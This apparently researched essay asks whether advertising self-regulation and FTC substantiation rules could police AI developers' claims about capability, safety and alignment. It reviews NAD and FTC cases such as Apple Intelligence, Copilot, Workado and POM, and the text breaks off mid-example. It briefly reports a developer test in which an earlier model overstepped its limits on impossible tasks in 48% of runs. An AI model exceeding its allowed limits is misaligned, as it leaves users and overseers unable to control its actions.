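# Can industry self-regulatory bodies police claims about AI capabilities and safety?

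## Advertising self-regulation and the claims AI developers make

In advertising self-regulation, an industry sets up and funds a body to judge whether advertisements are truthful. The main such body in the United States is the National Advertising Division (NAD), whose decisions can be appealed to the National Advertising Review Board (NARB). Both belong to BBB National Programs, an independent non-profit organisation. For most of its history, NAD has reviewed claims about things like toothpaste, mattresses and phone networks. It opened its first inquiries involving artificial intelligence in 2024, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025).

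The National Advertising Division has since reviewed AI claims including Apple's use of "Available Now" at the top of its web page for Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features the company promoted alongside the iPhone 16. The phone went on sale in September 2024 without any of those features. Apple released most of them in batches between late October 2024 and the end of March 2025, and by April 2025 it had still not released a promised upgrade to Siri, its voice assistant. These dates come from the decision that closed the case, *Apple Inc. Apple Intelligence* (2025).

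Nobody had to approve Apple's page before it was published, and NAD's staff opened the case afterwards on their own initiative. The claim was fairly easy to check because anyone with the phone could see that a feature was missing. Customers have almost no way to test other claims AI developers make, such as that a model outperforms its rivals, is safe to release, or stays within the limits its makers set. It is much less clear whether a body like NAD could police those claims.

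### How a case runs

According to BBB National Programs, the advertising industry founded NAD and NARB in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation of advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that enforces the law against deceptive advertising, backs them. FTC commissioner Mark Meador has said, "The FTC enforces advertising laws, and the NAD enforces advertising norms."

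BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025) sets out the current rules. They cover "national advertising", meaning paid commercial messages in any medium that aim to make a sale or to persuade people of the value of a company, product or service. The messages must reach all or a substantial part of the country, and the advertiser must control their content. The definition includes claims on a company's own website.

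A case begins when a company, a consumer or a non-profit group files a complaint, or when NAD opens a monitoring case on its own. A complaint has to identify the express claims (what the advertisement states in words) and the implied claims (what a reasonable reader also takes from it). In the Apple case, NAD listed express claims about what the new Siri could do and an implied claim that buyers could already use it, because the page described those features under "Available Now".

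The advertiser then has 15 business days to submit its evidence for the claims, known as substantiation. Apple submitted product demonstrations, technical support pages and press releases. US law requires an advertiser to have a "reasonable basis" for a claim before making it. The advertiser can share trade secrets with NAD alone, provided the challenger gets a summary. The challenger has 10 business days to reply and the advertiser another 10 to respond, after which NAD may meet with either side. A monitoring case has no outside challenger, so NAD both brings the case and decides it.

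NAD then issues a written decision. In Apple's case, it concluded that the claims about notifications, image generation and the ChatGPT integration were unsupported when Apple first made them. Apple pointed to a footnote saying that some features would arrive in the coming months, but NAD found that the footnote was too small, was too far from the claims and contradicted the headline. NAD accepted Apple's revised description of Siri, with a bold notice under each feature that it was still in development. It did not rule on a commercial showing the new Siri at work because Apple had agreed to drop it.

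An advertiser has five business days after an adverse decision to say whether it will comply or appeal. It can add a short comment, which NAD publishes with the decision. Apple wrote that it disagreed with some of the findings but would follow the recommendations.

Appeals go to a NARB panel, which normally has five members: three from companies that advertise, one from an advertising agency and one from the public. BBB National Programs (2026) named 93 people to the panel pool. Panelists may not work for a direct competitor of the advertiser in the case. The panel works from the evidence that NAD had but does not have to defer to NAD's conclusions. An advertiser has a right to appeal, while a challenger must first persuade the NARB chair that a different result is substantially likely.

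After the case closes, NAD can ask the advertiser to report within 10 business days on what it has changed. NAD can do this on its own initiative or at the request of a challenger or third party. If an advertiser refuses to take part or comply, NAD refers the matter to a government agency, usually the FTC, and announces the referral. It may also report the advertisement to the platform carrying it, such as Facebook. The FTC's director of consumer protection, Christopher Mufarrige, told NAD's 2025 conference that the agency would keep taking these referrals, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert's *Inside NAD 2025* (2025).

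The process described above is the standard track, which takes about 70 business days, or 14 weeks, before any appeal if both sides and NAD use all their time. The fast track, called SWIFT, is for a single well-defined issue that needs no complex evidence, and NAD aims to decide those cases within 20 business days. The complex track is for disputes with several expert reports or technical evidence that takes a long time to analyse, and the parties can agree a slower schedule. Filing fees for a company range from $8,000 for a small firm on the standard track to $79,000 for a very large one on the complex track, though NAD can waive them for hardship.

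A challenge to a developer's benchmark results or safety tests would presumably belong on the complex track, if NAD took it at all. NAD can call in outside experts, but it can also turn down a complaint "of such technical character" that it could not analyse the issues meaningfully. That exception might matter much more for a claim about how a neural network behaves when nothing indicates that it is being monitored than for a claim about diapers.

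NAD also cannot fine an advertiser, award damages to a competitor or customer, or subpoena documents. It relies on what the parties choose to submit and what its staff can find. A decision against an advertiser is a recommendation, not a finding that anyone broke the law. NAD does not endorse the advertisers it rules for, and the parties agree not to use its decisions for promotion, so a developer that won a case over a safety claim could not advertise its model as NAD-approved.

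### The size of the operation

NAD closed 143 cases in 2025, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026): 87 on the standard track, 26 on the fast track, 6 on the complex track and 24 compliance checks. Of these, 106 came from competitors, three from public-interest groups and none from consumers. NAD says its own monitoring accounts for about a fifth of its cases, but its table of outcomes lists 34 such cases, which is closer to a quarter.

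The National Advertising Division found the advertising fully supported in six cases. In 86, it recorded the claims as modified or discontinued, wholly or in part. Companies pay to challenge claims they expect to beat, so these figures don't show that most American advertising is false.

AI was a small part of this. NAD counts four AI matters among its monitoring cases for the year. Its list of decisions has five monitoring cases on products sold with AI features: Apple Intelligence, Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, Samsung refrigerators and two baby monitors. NAD closed one of the five without a ruling. The disputes mostly concerned what a feature did or whether it was available yet. The law firm Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* describes a later monitoring case, which NAD closed in August 2026. It concerned SafelyYou, which sells an AI system for detecting falls in care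 homes and had advertised "over 99% accuracy".

There is some reason to expect more such cases, because NAD's monitoring looks for, among other things, novel issues and claims that consumers cannot evaluate for themselves, and AI fits both. But many of the most consequential statements AI developers make do not look like advertisements. What counts as advertising is already disputed in other industries. Lawyers on BakerHostetler's *NAD Trips and Tricks 2026* (2026), a podcast transcript, listed the question among the themes of NAD's cases in the first half of 2026.

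### What AI developers say in public

The most important companies here are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained program behind a chatbot or coding assistant. These companies make claims about their models in several forms, some closer than others to the advertising that NAD usually handles.

Product advertisements are the closest fit for advertising self-regulation. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model as "Our most capable model for technical work". This compares the model with Anthropic's other models, so the claim is narrower than it may sound to a quick reader.

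Launch posts go into more detail, usually giving the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it called the model "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*. The word "tested" is important because the developer decides which benchmarks to run and which results to publish.

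Launch posts also contain safety claims. The same announcement described Fable 5 as a version of Mythos, a more powerful class of model, that had been made safe for general use. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of that class, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The claim therefore depends on how well the new safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with the model or asking it about sensitive biology.

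Other launch claims concern alignment, the degree to which a model pursues the goals and keeps to the limits its developers intend. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI called the model its best-aligned yet. It cited its own test, based on an earlier incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, of whether a model oversteps its limits when it faces a very hard or impossible task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when run without safeguards, while Astra did so in none. This result is much more specific than most advertising claims, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and reported the result, and one test only partly supports the general claim.

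A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, abilities and risks, and the big developers usually issue one with each major model. A reader who wanted to know how many trials lay behind Astra's 0%, or how OpenAI defined overstepping, would check the system card before the launch post. System cards read like technical reports and include unflattering results, but they also help persuade customers that a model is fit to use, so it is hard to say whether they count as advertising.

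In a safety policy, a developer sets out in advance which abilities it would treat as dangerous and what it would do if a model had them. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's policy. Reaching that threshold is a warning to a regulator, but a customer shopping for a security tool might well take it as a recommendation.

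Of the claims AI developers make, executives' forecasts and opinions least resemble conventional advertising. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra could eventually be seen as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and that he personally believes OpenAI has reached it, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company has not officially called the model AGI. Remarks like these probably shape public beliefs about AI more than benchmark tables do, and it is hard to say what evidence would disprove them.

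### What would have to be true

For NAD, or a new body modeled on it, to police statements like these, five conditions must all be met. A weakness in any one can make the others ineffective. For example, a body that would judge every case correctly is no use if nobody brings one.

1. The statements are claims of the right kind. A product page plainly falls within NAD's definition of advertising. A system card or an answer at a press briefing may not. Some of what remains will be puffery, praise too vague or subjective to be proved true or false, which needs no evidence at all.

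2. Evidence can support or refute them. Release dates settled the Apple case. "Best-aligned" has no equivalent, and people who study alignment for a living disagree about what a good test of it would be.

3. Someone complains. Competitors bring most of NAD's cases, and they have a reason to attack overclaiming, which is saying that a model is more capable, safer or better aligned than the evidence supports. They have much less reason to attack underclaiming, where a developer understates or leaves out what a model can do, what risks it carries or what has gone wrong with it. An omission is also harder to spot, and harder to quote in a complaint.

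4. The judge is independent, and knows enough to judge. Industry money pays for the system and advertisers fill three of the five seats on a normal appeal panel. Barring direct competitors from a panel is a sensible rule for soap. In frontier AI it would exclude many of the people best able to read the evidence, because they work for the rivals.

5. The loser obeys. NAD can publish its decision and call in the FTC. Everything else depends on how much a developer with billions of dollars riding on a launch minds either of those.

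## The rule that evidence must come before the claim

When NAD faulted Apple for advertising features that iPhone buyers could not yet use, it applied a rule that the FTC had set out in 1972, in a case about a sunburn treatment. Pfizer had run television commercials claiming that its product, Un-Burn, "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast". FTC staff objected that Pfizer had no well-controlled scientific studies to support these claims. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, describes fairly thin evidence. Pfizer had tests in which guinea pigs were injected with one ingredient, and a record of doctors using the ingredients on sunburn for at least 50 years. Nobody had tested whether Un-Burn relieved pain in people before the campaign began.

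The commissioners held that Pfizer needed a "reasonable basis" for these claims before the commercials ran, even if Un-Burn turned out to work, though that basis did not have to include well-controlled studies. They reasoned that if a company sells a product on a claim it has never checked, customers have to buy the product to find out whether the claim is true, and competitors may lose those customers in the meantime. The commissioners thought the company should pay to check the claim instead. Cas Hobbs, who helped draft the opinion as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, later wrote that it shifted the burden of proof in false advertising cases "in a major and lasting way".

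### Why a true claim can still be deceptive

The Pfizer opinion treated an unsupported claim as unfair. In its policy statement on advertising substantiation, the FTC (1984) explained why such a claim is also deceptive. A company that makes an objective claim also implies that it has good grounds for it. If a company advertises that an air purifier removes 99% of smoke, people assume that somebody measured this, and they would rely on the claim less if they knew nobody had. If nobody did, the advertisement misleads them about the evidence, even if the purifier does remove 99%.

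Suppose a developer advertises in March that its coding model introduces fewer security flaws than human programmers do, without having tested the claim, and in June an outside laboratory finds that it is true. The developer still broke the law in March. The FTC might well take no action, because the commissioners wrote in 1984 that a complaint is often inappropriate once later evidence has proved the claim. They may also use later evidence to judge whether a gap in the original evidence mattered in practice, or to write a narrower order. But they will not delay a case while a company looks for proof, and a company cannot replace inadequate evidence with entirely new evidence. If the FTC charges that a claim is false, rather than unsupported, the timing of the evidence does not matter.

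This rule helps anyone who has to judge claims about AI. It may be impossible to establish on launch day whether a model is safe. It is much easier to find out what evidence the developer had that day, although someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### The Pfizer factors

The FTC decides case by case what counts as a reasonable basis, using six considerations known as the Pfizer factors. The National Advertising Division cited the same six in its Apple decision.

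The evidence an advertiser needs depends partly on the type of product. The commissioners wrote in 1972 that some hazardous products would require scientific or medical tests, while for others a literature review or the judgment of experienced experts might be enough. A general-purpose AI model is hard to classify this way because it has so many uses. The same model might draft a wedding toast and check a hospital's network for intruders, so the evidence required would presumably have to depend on the use the developer advertises.

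How much evidence a claim needs also depends on its type. A safety claim about a potentially dangerous product needs more support than a performance claim that would cost the buyer a few dollars if it were false. The FTC took a similar approach in a 1963 case about an inflatable swimming aid that fitted inside a bathing suit. The commissioners let the seller call it "invisible" because they thought the claim too far-fetched to bother with, but they found it deceptive to call the wearer "unsinkable". By the same logic, a developer would need better evidence to say that a model is safe to release than to say that it writes good emails. Specific claims also need specific support, so "99% accurate" requires data even where "accurate" might not.

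Most statements about a model's safeguards would need stronger evidence because of the consequences if they were false. For example, a company might give an AI agent access to its customer records because the developer advertised that the agent stays within its permissions. If that claim is false, the mistake could cost the company far more than it paid for the subscription.

The benefit of a true claim is a reason to require less proof, because requiring too much can keep useful information from the public. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* gives the example of health information in cereal advertising, where an error would have done little harm and accurate information had an enormous benefit. A truthful claim that one model resists misuse better than its rivals could be similarly valuable, especially if it led developers to compete on safety.

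Evidence also costs more for some claims than for others. A developer can run a public benchmark fairly cheaply, so it would have little excuse for advertising a score it had not measured. Ruling out rare failures is much more expensive. If a model behaves well in all of 3,000 independent trials, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 tries, and only in situations like those in the test.

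The remaining factor is how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the standards for AI performance claims as still developing. The firm expected companies would probably need to provide information about how they trained and tested the model.

For a claim about alignment, these considerations conflict. The harm from a false claim is a reason to demand a lot of evidence, while the difficulty of testing is a reason to demand less. The FTC has no formula for weighing them.

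### What the reader takes from it

Whoever judges an advertiser's evidence must first decide what the advertiser claimed. *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), a ruling on pomegranate juice advertising by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sets out how the FTC does this. The agency looks at the "net impression" of the whole advertisement, including the pictures, and asks whether at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers would probably take a given message from it. If so, the advertiser needs evidence for that message, whether express or implied. The FTC recognised in 1984 that companies are unlikely to have evidence for messages they do not think they are sending, but it expects them to anticipate reasonable readings.

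The FTC must also show that the claim is material, meaning it could affect a customer's decision to buy. Materiality is rarely an issue at NAD because, as BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s* points out, competitors are unlikely to spend money challenging a claim that customers do not care about.

An advertiser makes an establishment claim when it says science has shown that its product works. For these claims, the FTC generally sets the Pfizer factors aside and requires the level of proof advertised. A company that writes "two clinical trials show" must have two clinical trials that show what it claims, while one that writes "medically proven" or fills the page with medical symbols needs enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community.

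AI launch posts contain many claims like this. A developer that reports a benchmark score needs to have obtained that score, on that benchmark, in the way it described. A developer that calls a model its best-aligned yet and then cites test results is arguably making a claim closer to "medically proven". An exception covers advertisers who merely describe research in enough detail for a consumer to judge its validity. OpenAI told readers what its Astra test measured, which would count in its favour, though few customers could judge from a launch post whether the test was good.

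FTC orders often require "competent and reliable scientific evidence". In the POM order, the commissioners defined this partly as studies that people in the profession generally accept as accurate and reliable. For disease claims, they also required the evidence to be sufficient in light of all the relevant research, so the company could not rely only on favorable studies.

### How much proof a health claim can need

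POM Wonderful sells pomegranate juice and supplements. By 2010 the company, its owners and an affiliate had spent more than $35 million on medical research, and they advertised the results as evidence that the products could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction.

One of the heart studies had 19 patients with narrowed arteries, ten of whom drank concentrated juice every day for a year. The thickness of their artery walls fell by "up to 30%". POM then sponsored two larger trials, with 73 and 289 patients, and neither found a statistically significant difference between the juice and a placebo. POM kept advertising the 30% figure without mentioning the larger trials.

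The erectile dysfunction study gave 53 men two questionnaires. On a validated 15-question survey, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between juice and placebo about three times in four (p = 0.72). On an unvalidated single question, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058, against 0.05). POM advertised the result from the single question. The same problem can arise when an AI developer chooses which benchmarks to include in its launch chart.

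The prostate study had no control group. It followed 46 men who had already had surgery or other treatment, and a marker of tumour growth slowed after they began drinking the juice. The lead researcher noted that this marker commonly slows after such treatment anyway.

The FTC commissioners found 36 of POM's advertisements and promotional items false or misleading. They concluded that claims like these required at least one randomized controlled trial, in which researchers assign people by chance to the product or a comparison group. They also ordered POM to have at least two such trials before making any future disease claim.

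The appeals court upheld the finding against POM and the requirement for one trial, but it struck down the blanket requirement for two. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, but it requires a "reasonable fit" between a restriction on commercial speech and the deception the government wants to prevent. The judges reasoned that even if every expert considered a single large, well-run trial conclusive, the FTC's order would have kept POM from telling customers about the result unless it misleadingly called the evidence inconclusive. The ruling still allowed the FTC to require two trials for a particular kind of claim if it could justify doing so, as it had for comparisons between painkillers.

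A federal rule that no developer may call a model safe without two outside audits could face the same objection. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so NAD, as a private body, could in principle ask for more evidence than the FTC can. But if an advertiser refused, NAD would have to refer the case to an agency that might not be able to require as much.

The judges also confirmed that when the FTC seeks only an order to stop misleading claims, it does not have to prove that anyone knew they were misleading. In such a case, a developer could not defend a claim about alignment by showing that its staff sincerely believed it.

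### Workado

In April 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, over the accuracy of a tool that was supposed to detect whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy on text from programs including ChatGPT and Claude. The complaint also quotes the company advertising a "pro version" that could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content".

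The model behind Workado's tool was "roberta-academic-detector", a free download from Hugging Face that Workado had not built or trained. Workado told customers that the tool was trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays, but the FTC alleged that its training data consisted of abstracts of scholarly articles, as Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025) recounts. CyberScoop reported that the training covered ChatGPT but no other company's model.

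Workado's users submitted text such as marketing copy. Independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text, which the FTC's consumer protection director compared to a coin toss. The mismatch resembles the one in the Un-Burn case, where the evidence came from injections into guinea pigs but the claim was about a product people put on their skin. A developer could make the same mistake by testing a model in a simulated office and then advertising how it behaves in real offices.

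The FTC alleged that the 98% claim was false, misleading or unsupported when Workado made it. Making the claim without competent evidence would have been a violation by itself, so the FTC did not need the 53% result to show one, although that result surely made the case easier to explain.

The order became final on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Its terms appear in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025):

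- Workado may not make claims about how well its AI detection products work unless the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them, sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness".
- It must keep that evidence and, within a day of making a claim, post a description of it on the product's web page.
- It must email eligible customers about the settlement.
- It must report to the FTC on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more years. With some exceptions, the order lasts 20 years.

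Workado paid no fine, but each future violation could cost it up to $53,088. The posting requirement is probably the most interesting for frontier developers, because it resembles what they already do voluntarily when they publish a system card alongside a launch. The word "timeliness" could also matter to them, because a test of last year's model may be poor evidence for this year's.

Workado was an easy case, though, because its claim was a number that anyone could check by collecting texts of known origin, running the tool on them and counting the mistakes. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) records that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no judge has considered how much testing would have justified the 98% figure. The appeals court in the POM case found earlier settlements of little help because the FTC had not had to explain in them why it wanted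 a particular amount of evidence.

### When experts disagree

The *Duke Law Journal* note complained in 1973 that an advertiser could conscientiously work through the Pfizer factors and the FTC could reach the opposite result by the same procedure. It also questioned whether Congress had intended such a standard. During debate on the 1938 law that extended the FTC's powers to protect consumers, Senator Burton Wheeler, who co-wrote it, said the agency should not proceed against statements on which opinions could differ, such as a manufacturer's sincere claim that his rayon was the best in the world. The law now treats much praise of that sort as puffery, and courts have long accepted the reasonable basis rule, but the complaint about vagueness still has some force.

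In the POM case, specialists in heart disease and urology testified that their fields required randomized trials for claims like POM's, but some of POM's own experts disagreed. The appeals court declined to choose between them. It could ask only whether the record contained enough evidence to support the FTC's finding, and it concluded that the record did. In practice, when experts are divided, the agency's choice of experts largely settles the matter.

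That seems tolerable when one group of experts is describing what doctors have required for decades. It is more worrying when the question is whether a test predicts how a model will behave once it has real power. Researchers have no comparable established practice to rely on, so a judge might just be siding with one school of thought.

The commissioners in the Pfizer case said they would check that tests existed, that their general quality was adequate and that the advertiser had been reasonable to rely on them, but would not try to settle disputes between testing experts. A judge of AI claims could do the same, and would catch cases like Workado's without needing a theory of alignment.

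The other reply is that the advertiser chooses what to claim. POM argued that randomized trials were too expensive, and the court answered that it could have made a weaker claim and clearly disclosed the limits of its research. Calling a study "promising" or "preliminary" was not enough, because those words still made it sound favorable. The FTC suggested that calling the evidence "inconclusive" might have been enough. Similarly, OpenAI could advertise that Astra did not overstep its limits in any run of one in-house test, and add that this does not establish how it will behave elsewhere. OpenAI would need little more than accurate records of the test to support that claim.

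This second reply mostly works, because it lets a judge hold developers to what they can show without having to decide which researchers are right. But readers have to come away with the narrow claim. If OpenAI put that careful sentence under a headline calling Astra its best-aligned model yet, most readers would probably remember the headline, and OpenAI would need evidence for the headline's claim too.

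## What advertising watchdogs have decided about AI products

NAD's decisions on AI products mostly concern this gap between what a company can show and what readers take from its advertising. Since 2024, NAD has opened cases on products from Google, Apple, Microsoft and Samsung, on three AI products for babies and on two systems that detect falls. It opened all nine itself, without a complaint from a competitor.

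### Demonstrations and release dates

Only one of these cases was about a frontier model. Google introduced Gemini, its large language model, in December 2023 and demonstrated its abilities in a video on YouTube and on Gemini's web page. NAD asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responds to spoken and video prompts, and how quickly, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024).

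Google agreed to unlist its Gemini demonstration video, so that it would no longer come up in searches, and not to post it on other channels. People could still watch it alongside a blog post in which Google explained how it had made the demonstration. The National Advertising Division (NAD) announced this in September 2024, nine months after Gemini's launch, and never ruled on whether the video was misleading. The outcome seems sensible, because a viewer who knows how Google made the video can judge it better, but it gives other developers no guidance on how far they can edit a demonstration.

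NAD had a second chance to rule on an AI demonstration when it reviewed Apple's commercial for the new Siri, but Apple withdrew the commercial before NAD ruled. NAD still cited the general rule from an earlier decision about dishwashing liquid, which says that a demonstration must be truthful, accurate and supported by reliable testing.

In the Apple case, NAD decided only the question of timing. Apple's demonstrations showed that its features worked, but NAD wanted to know whether they worked when Apple first called them "Available Now". Priority notifications, for example, arrived only ten days before NAD closed the case.

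In its Apple case, the National Advertising Division (NAD, 2025) relied on its 2017 decision about AT&T's fiber internet service, which required advertisers to say in the main claim if a service is "less available than available". Apple pointed to its press releases and a support page that listed the current features, but these were on separate pages that the claims did not link to. NAD quoted its 2024 decision on the company AI-Pro.org, which required disclosures to be prominent, easy to read and close to the claims they qualify.

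This reasoning would apply fairly directly to an AI developer that announces a model's new abilities before most customers can use them. NAD allows companies to advertise a forthcoming product as long as they don't imply that it is already available.

### Evidence that does not fit the claim

In Microsoft's case, the company had evidence, but it measured the wrong thing. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, PowerPoint and the company's other office programs. Microsoft advertised that 67% of users say they are more productive after 6 weeks with it, 70% after 10 weeks and 75% after more than 10 weeks.

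The figures came from a Microsoft survey that asked 885 business users about the benefits they perceived, using a five-point agreement scale (National Advertising Division [NAD], Copilot decision, 2025). NAD accepted that the survey showed users perceived themselves as more productive, but called it a poor fit for an objective claim. People know that Copilot is supposed to make them more productive, which may influence their answers.

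Microsoft replied that people have to perceive a benefit before they will use a tool and gain from it. It had also written that users "say" they are more productive, which was literally true. NAD didn't think the word "say" was enough, because the exact percentages and time periods made the claim look like a measurement of productivity. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

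This reading is fairly strict but reasonable. The survey grouped people by how long they had used Copilot. If each group contained different people, rather than the same people asked three times, the rise from 67% to 75% might only mean that users who found Copilot less useful had stopped using it before the tenth week. Readers of the advertisement could not tell whether this had happened.

A better test would time people doing the same work with and without Copilot. Microsoft had claimed on its website that people completed everyday tasks 29% faster and wrote first drafts 43% faster, and these speed claims were the easiest to test. It had also advertised a projected return on investment of 112% to 457% over three years. Microsoft told NAD during the inquiry that it had already removed all these claims in the ordinary course of business and would not bring them back, so NAD neither examined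 the evidence for them nor ruled on them.

Microsoft did better on Copilot's document length limits. Copilot could summarize documents of up to 80,000 words and rewrite documents of up to 3,000. NAD found that the website implied there were no material limits, and that the support pages listing them were too hard to find. But Microsoft's records showed that very few customers had complained about the limits and very few requests had failed because of them. NAD concluded that the limits did not affect how people used Copilot and asked for no change.

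Usage data is good evidence about file sizes, but it would be much weaker evidence that a developer could leave out a safety limitation, because even a very rare failure may be disastrous for the customer it affects.

The remaining dispute was over Business Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft also called Copilot. Microsoft used phrases like "seamlessly" and "in the flow of work", which NAD checked against the Cambridge Dictionary. Copilot in Word could create a Word document, but Business Chat could only produce text for the user to copy and paste. NAD thought customers might not realize this and recommended that Microsoft disclose it.

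Microsoft argued that its main audience was corporate technology decision-makers, who typically spend around nine months in a sales process and can ask questions throughout. NAD answered that even expert buyers are entitled to accurate advertising, and that a salesperson's later explanation cannot cure a misleading claim that drew the customer in. Frontier developers also sell to large companies, so they could expect the same answer.

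NAD also recognized in the Copilot decision that an emerging technology may have no standard test. It said that it had accepted companies' own tests under certain conditions and that evidence need not be perfect. NAD would therefore not automatically reject a developer's in-house safety test, though it would still ask whether the test matched the claim.

### Claims to be better than rivals

Samsung advertised "the industry's smartest fridge". NAD decided that readers would take this as a comparison with other refrigerators on both internet-connected features and AI, though it could perhaps have treated it as an empty boast. It found the claim supported because Samsung's SmartThings app and hub were unique, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Samsung Bespoke Refrigerator Claims Supported* (2025). That seems generous, because a feature can be unique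 without making a refrigerator smarter than its rivals, and an app and a hub sound more like evidence of connectivity than of AI.

Samsung agreed to stop giving the impression that its "smart" refrigerators had the same features as its AI ones. NAD accepted Samsung's claim of energy savings of up to 10% with an AI mode, but wanted the company to make clear that customers needed a phone app to get the additional savings.

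NAD was stricter with SafelyYou, whose AI system detects falls in care homes. It recommended that SafelyYou stop advertising "industry-leading capabilities and reliability" because the company had no reliable evidence comparing its system with others, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026).

AI developers often make comparisons of this sort. When OpenAI calls a model its best-aligned yet, it at least has access to all the models it is comparing. A developer that called its model the best-aligned in the industry would also need to test its rivals' models under fair conditions.

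### Two baby products and a test for AI claims

NAD's most useful guidance on the evidence needed for AI claims comes from two cases about products advertised as understanding babies. The first involved the Tiny Traveler, a baby monitor from Horizon Brands with an AI chip in its camera. Horizon advertised that the monitor could detect laughing and crying and alert parents when a baby stood up or crossed a "virtual fence".

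NAD began by checking whether the monitor used AI. It concluded from product inspection reports and documents about the chip that "AI-Powered" was accurate. This was the only 2025 case in which NAD directly evaluated the technical evidence for such a claim, according to the law firm Katten's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims*.

In Horizon's own tests, the monitor was about 89% accurate for laughing, 78% for crying and 90% for the virtual fence (BBB National Programs, 2025). NAD considered the laughing and crying tests too limited to support Horizon's claims as presented. The monitor worked only when the baby was in the frame and at a certain distance from the camera, and NAD wanted Horizon to disclose these limits clearly.

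It is unclear how much testing would have been enough. *NAD Examines AI Claims*, a lawyer's account published by Kelley Drye, mentions the small sample and notes that NAD seemed concerned that Horizon had not shown it the method behind the motion tests. It adds that it is hard to tell exactly where NAD thought the evidence on emotions fell short.

NAD was clearer about Horizon's safety claims. Horizon had told parents that the monitor would "ensure" their baby's safety and let them "rest easy". NAD distinguished between giving parents information they can act on and assuring them that their child is safe, and found no support for the assurance. A 90% accuracy figure for motion alerts could not have supported it anyway. Horizon also agreed to drop the slogan "Always Safe, Always Close".

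AI developers could easily run into the same problem. A company that has tested a filter for dangerous requests can report how often the filter worked, but it is making a different claim if it says that customers can therefore trust the model.

The other case, which NAD decided in March 2026, was about a bassinet. Dorel, which sells baby products under the Maxi-Cosi brand, advertised that its CryAssist technology uses AI to "translate" a baby's cries and let parents know if the baby might be sleepy, fussy, gassy, agitated or hungry. The Swiss company Zoundream developed the technology.

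Kelley Drye's *NAD Decision Provides Guidance on Substantiating AI Claims* quotes the test that NAD applied. It has three parts:

1. The training data. What did the developer use to teach the model?
2. Testing and validation. How well does the model perform on new data that it did not learn from?
3. The product. Does this particular model still perform once it is inside the thing the company is selling?

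According to BBB National Programs' *Advertising Watchdogs Find Dorel's AI-Related Claims Supported* (2026), Dorel submitted peer-reviewed research on the underlying model and evidence of how the technology performed in its devices. The model distinguished types of cries with about 92% accuracy, in line with the 89% to 94% in existing research. Dorel also showed that the model remained accurate once installed in its bassinets, and NAD found the claim supported.

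Like many accuracy figures for AI systems, the 92% figure measures how often the model agreed with labels chosen by people. A baby can't confirm that it was gassy, so someone had to decide what each recorded cry meant. It helped that Dorel told parents only what the baby "might" be feeling.

The three questions are a good starting point for judging other AI products. Workado, whose AI detector the FTC challenged in 2025, would have had trouble with all three because it advertised a model trained on scholarly abstracts as a detector for every kind of writing. The third question could be the hardest for a frontier model. Developers add instructions, tools and safeguards to a model before they sell it and often update it afterwards, so test results for the bare model may not describe what customers get.

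The Dorel test is still much easier to apply to a bassinet than to a model that people use for almost anything. CryAssist performs one task and has five possible answers. For a general-purpose model, a judge can't tell from the test which new data would be representative, or what would count as a correct response when the claim is about the model's goals.

### Ninety-nine percent accuracy and the false alarms

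Kami Vision sells a camera system meant to detect falls at home and alert a caregiver. Kelley Drye's *NAD Continues to Scrutinize AI Claims* quotes a line from the company's advertising, "99% accuracy, meaning no more false alerts". Elsewhere, the company claimed 99.5% accuracy.

NAD never evaluated these numbers, because Kami agreed to drop the claims permanently. Kelley Drye reported that Kami had told NAD it no longer marketed the system. BBB National Programs' *In National Advertising Division Inquiry, Kami Vision Voluntarily Discontinues Claims* (2026) mentions only that the company was revising its website.

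The claim is worth examining anyway, because 99% accuracy does not mean what Kami said it means. Suppose the system divides its video into short clips and one clip in 10,000 shows a fall. Suppose also that the system has 99% sensitivity, so it raises an alert for 99% of real falls, and 99% specificity, so it correctly stays silent for 99% of the clips without a fall. A million clips would then produce these results:

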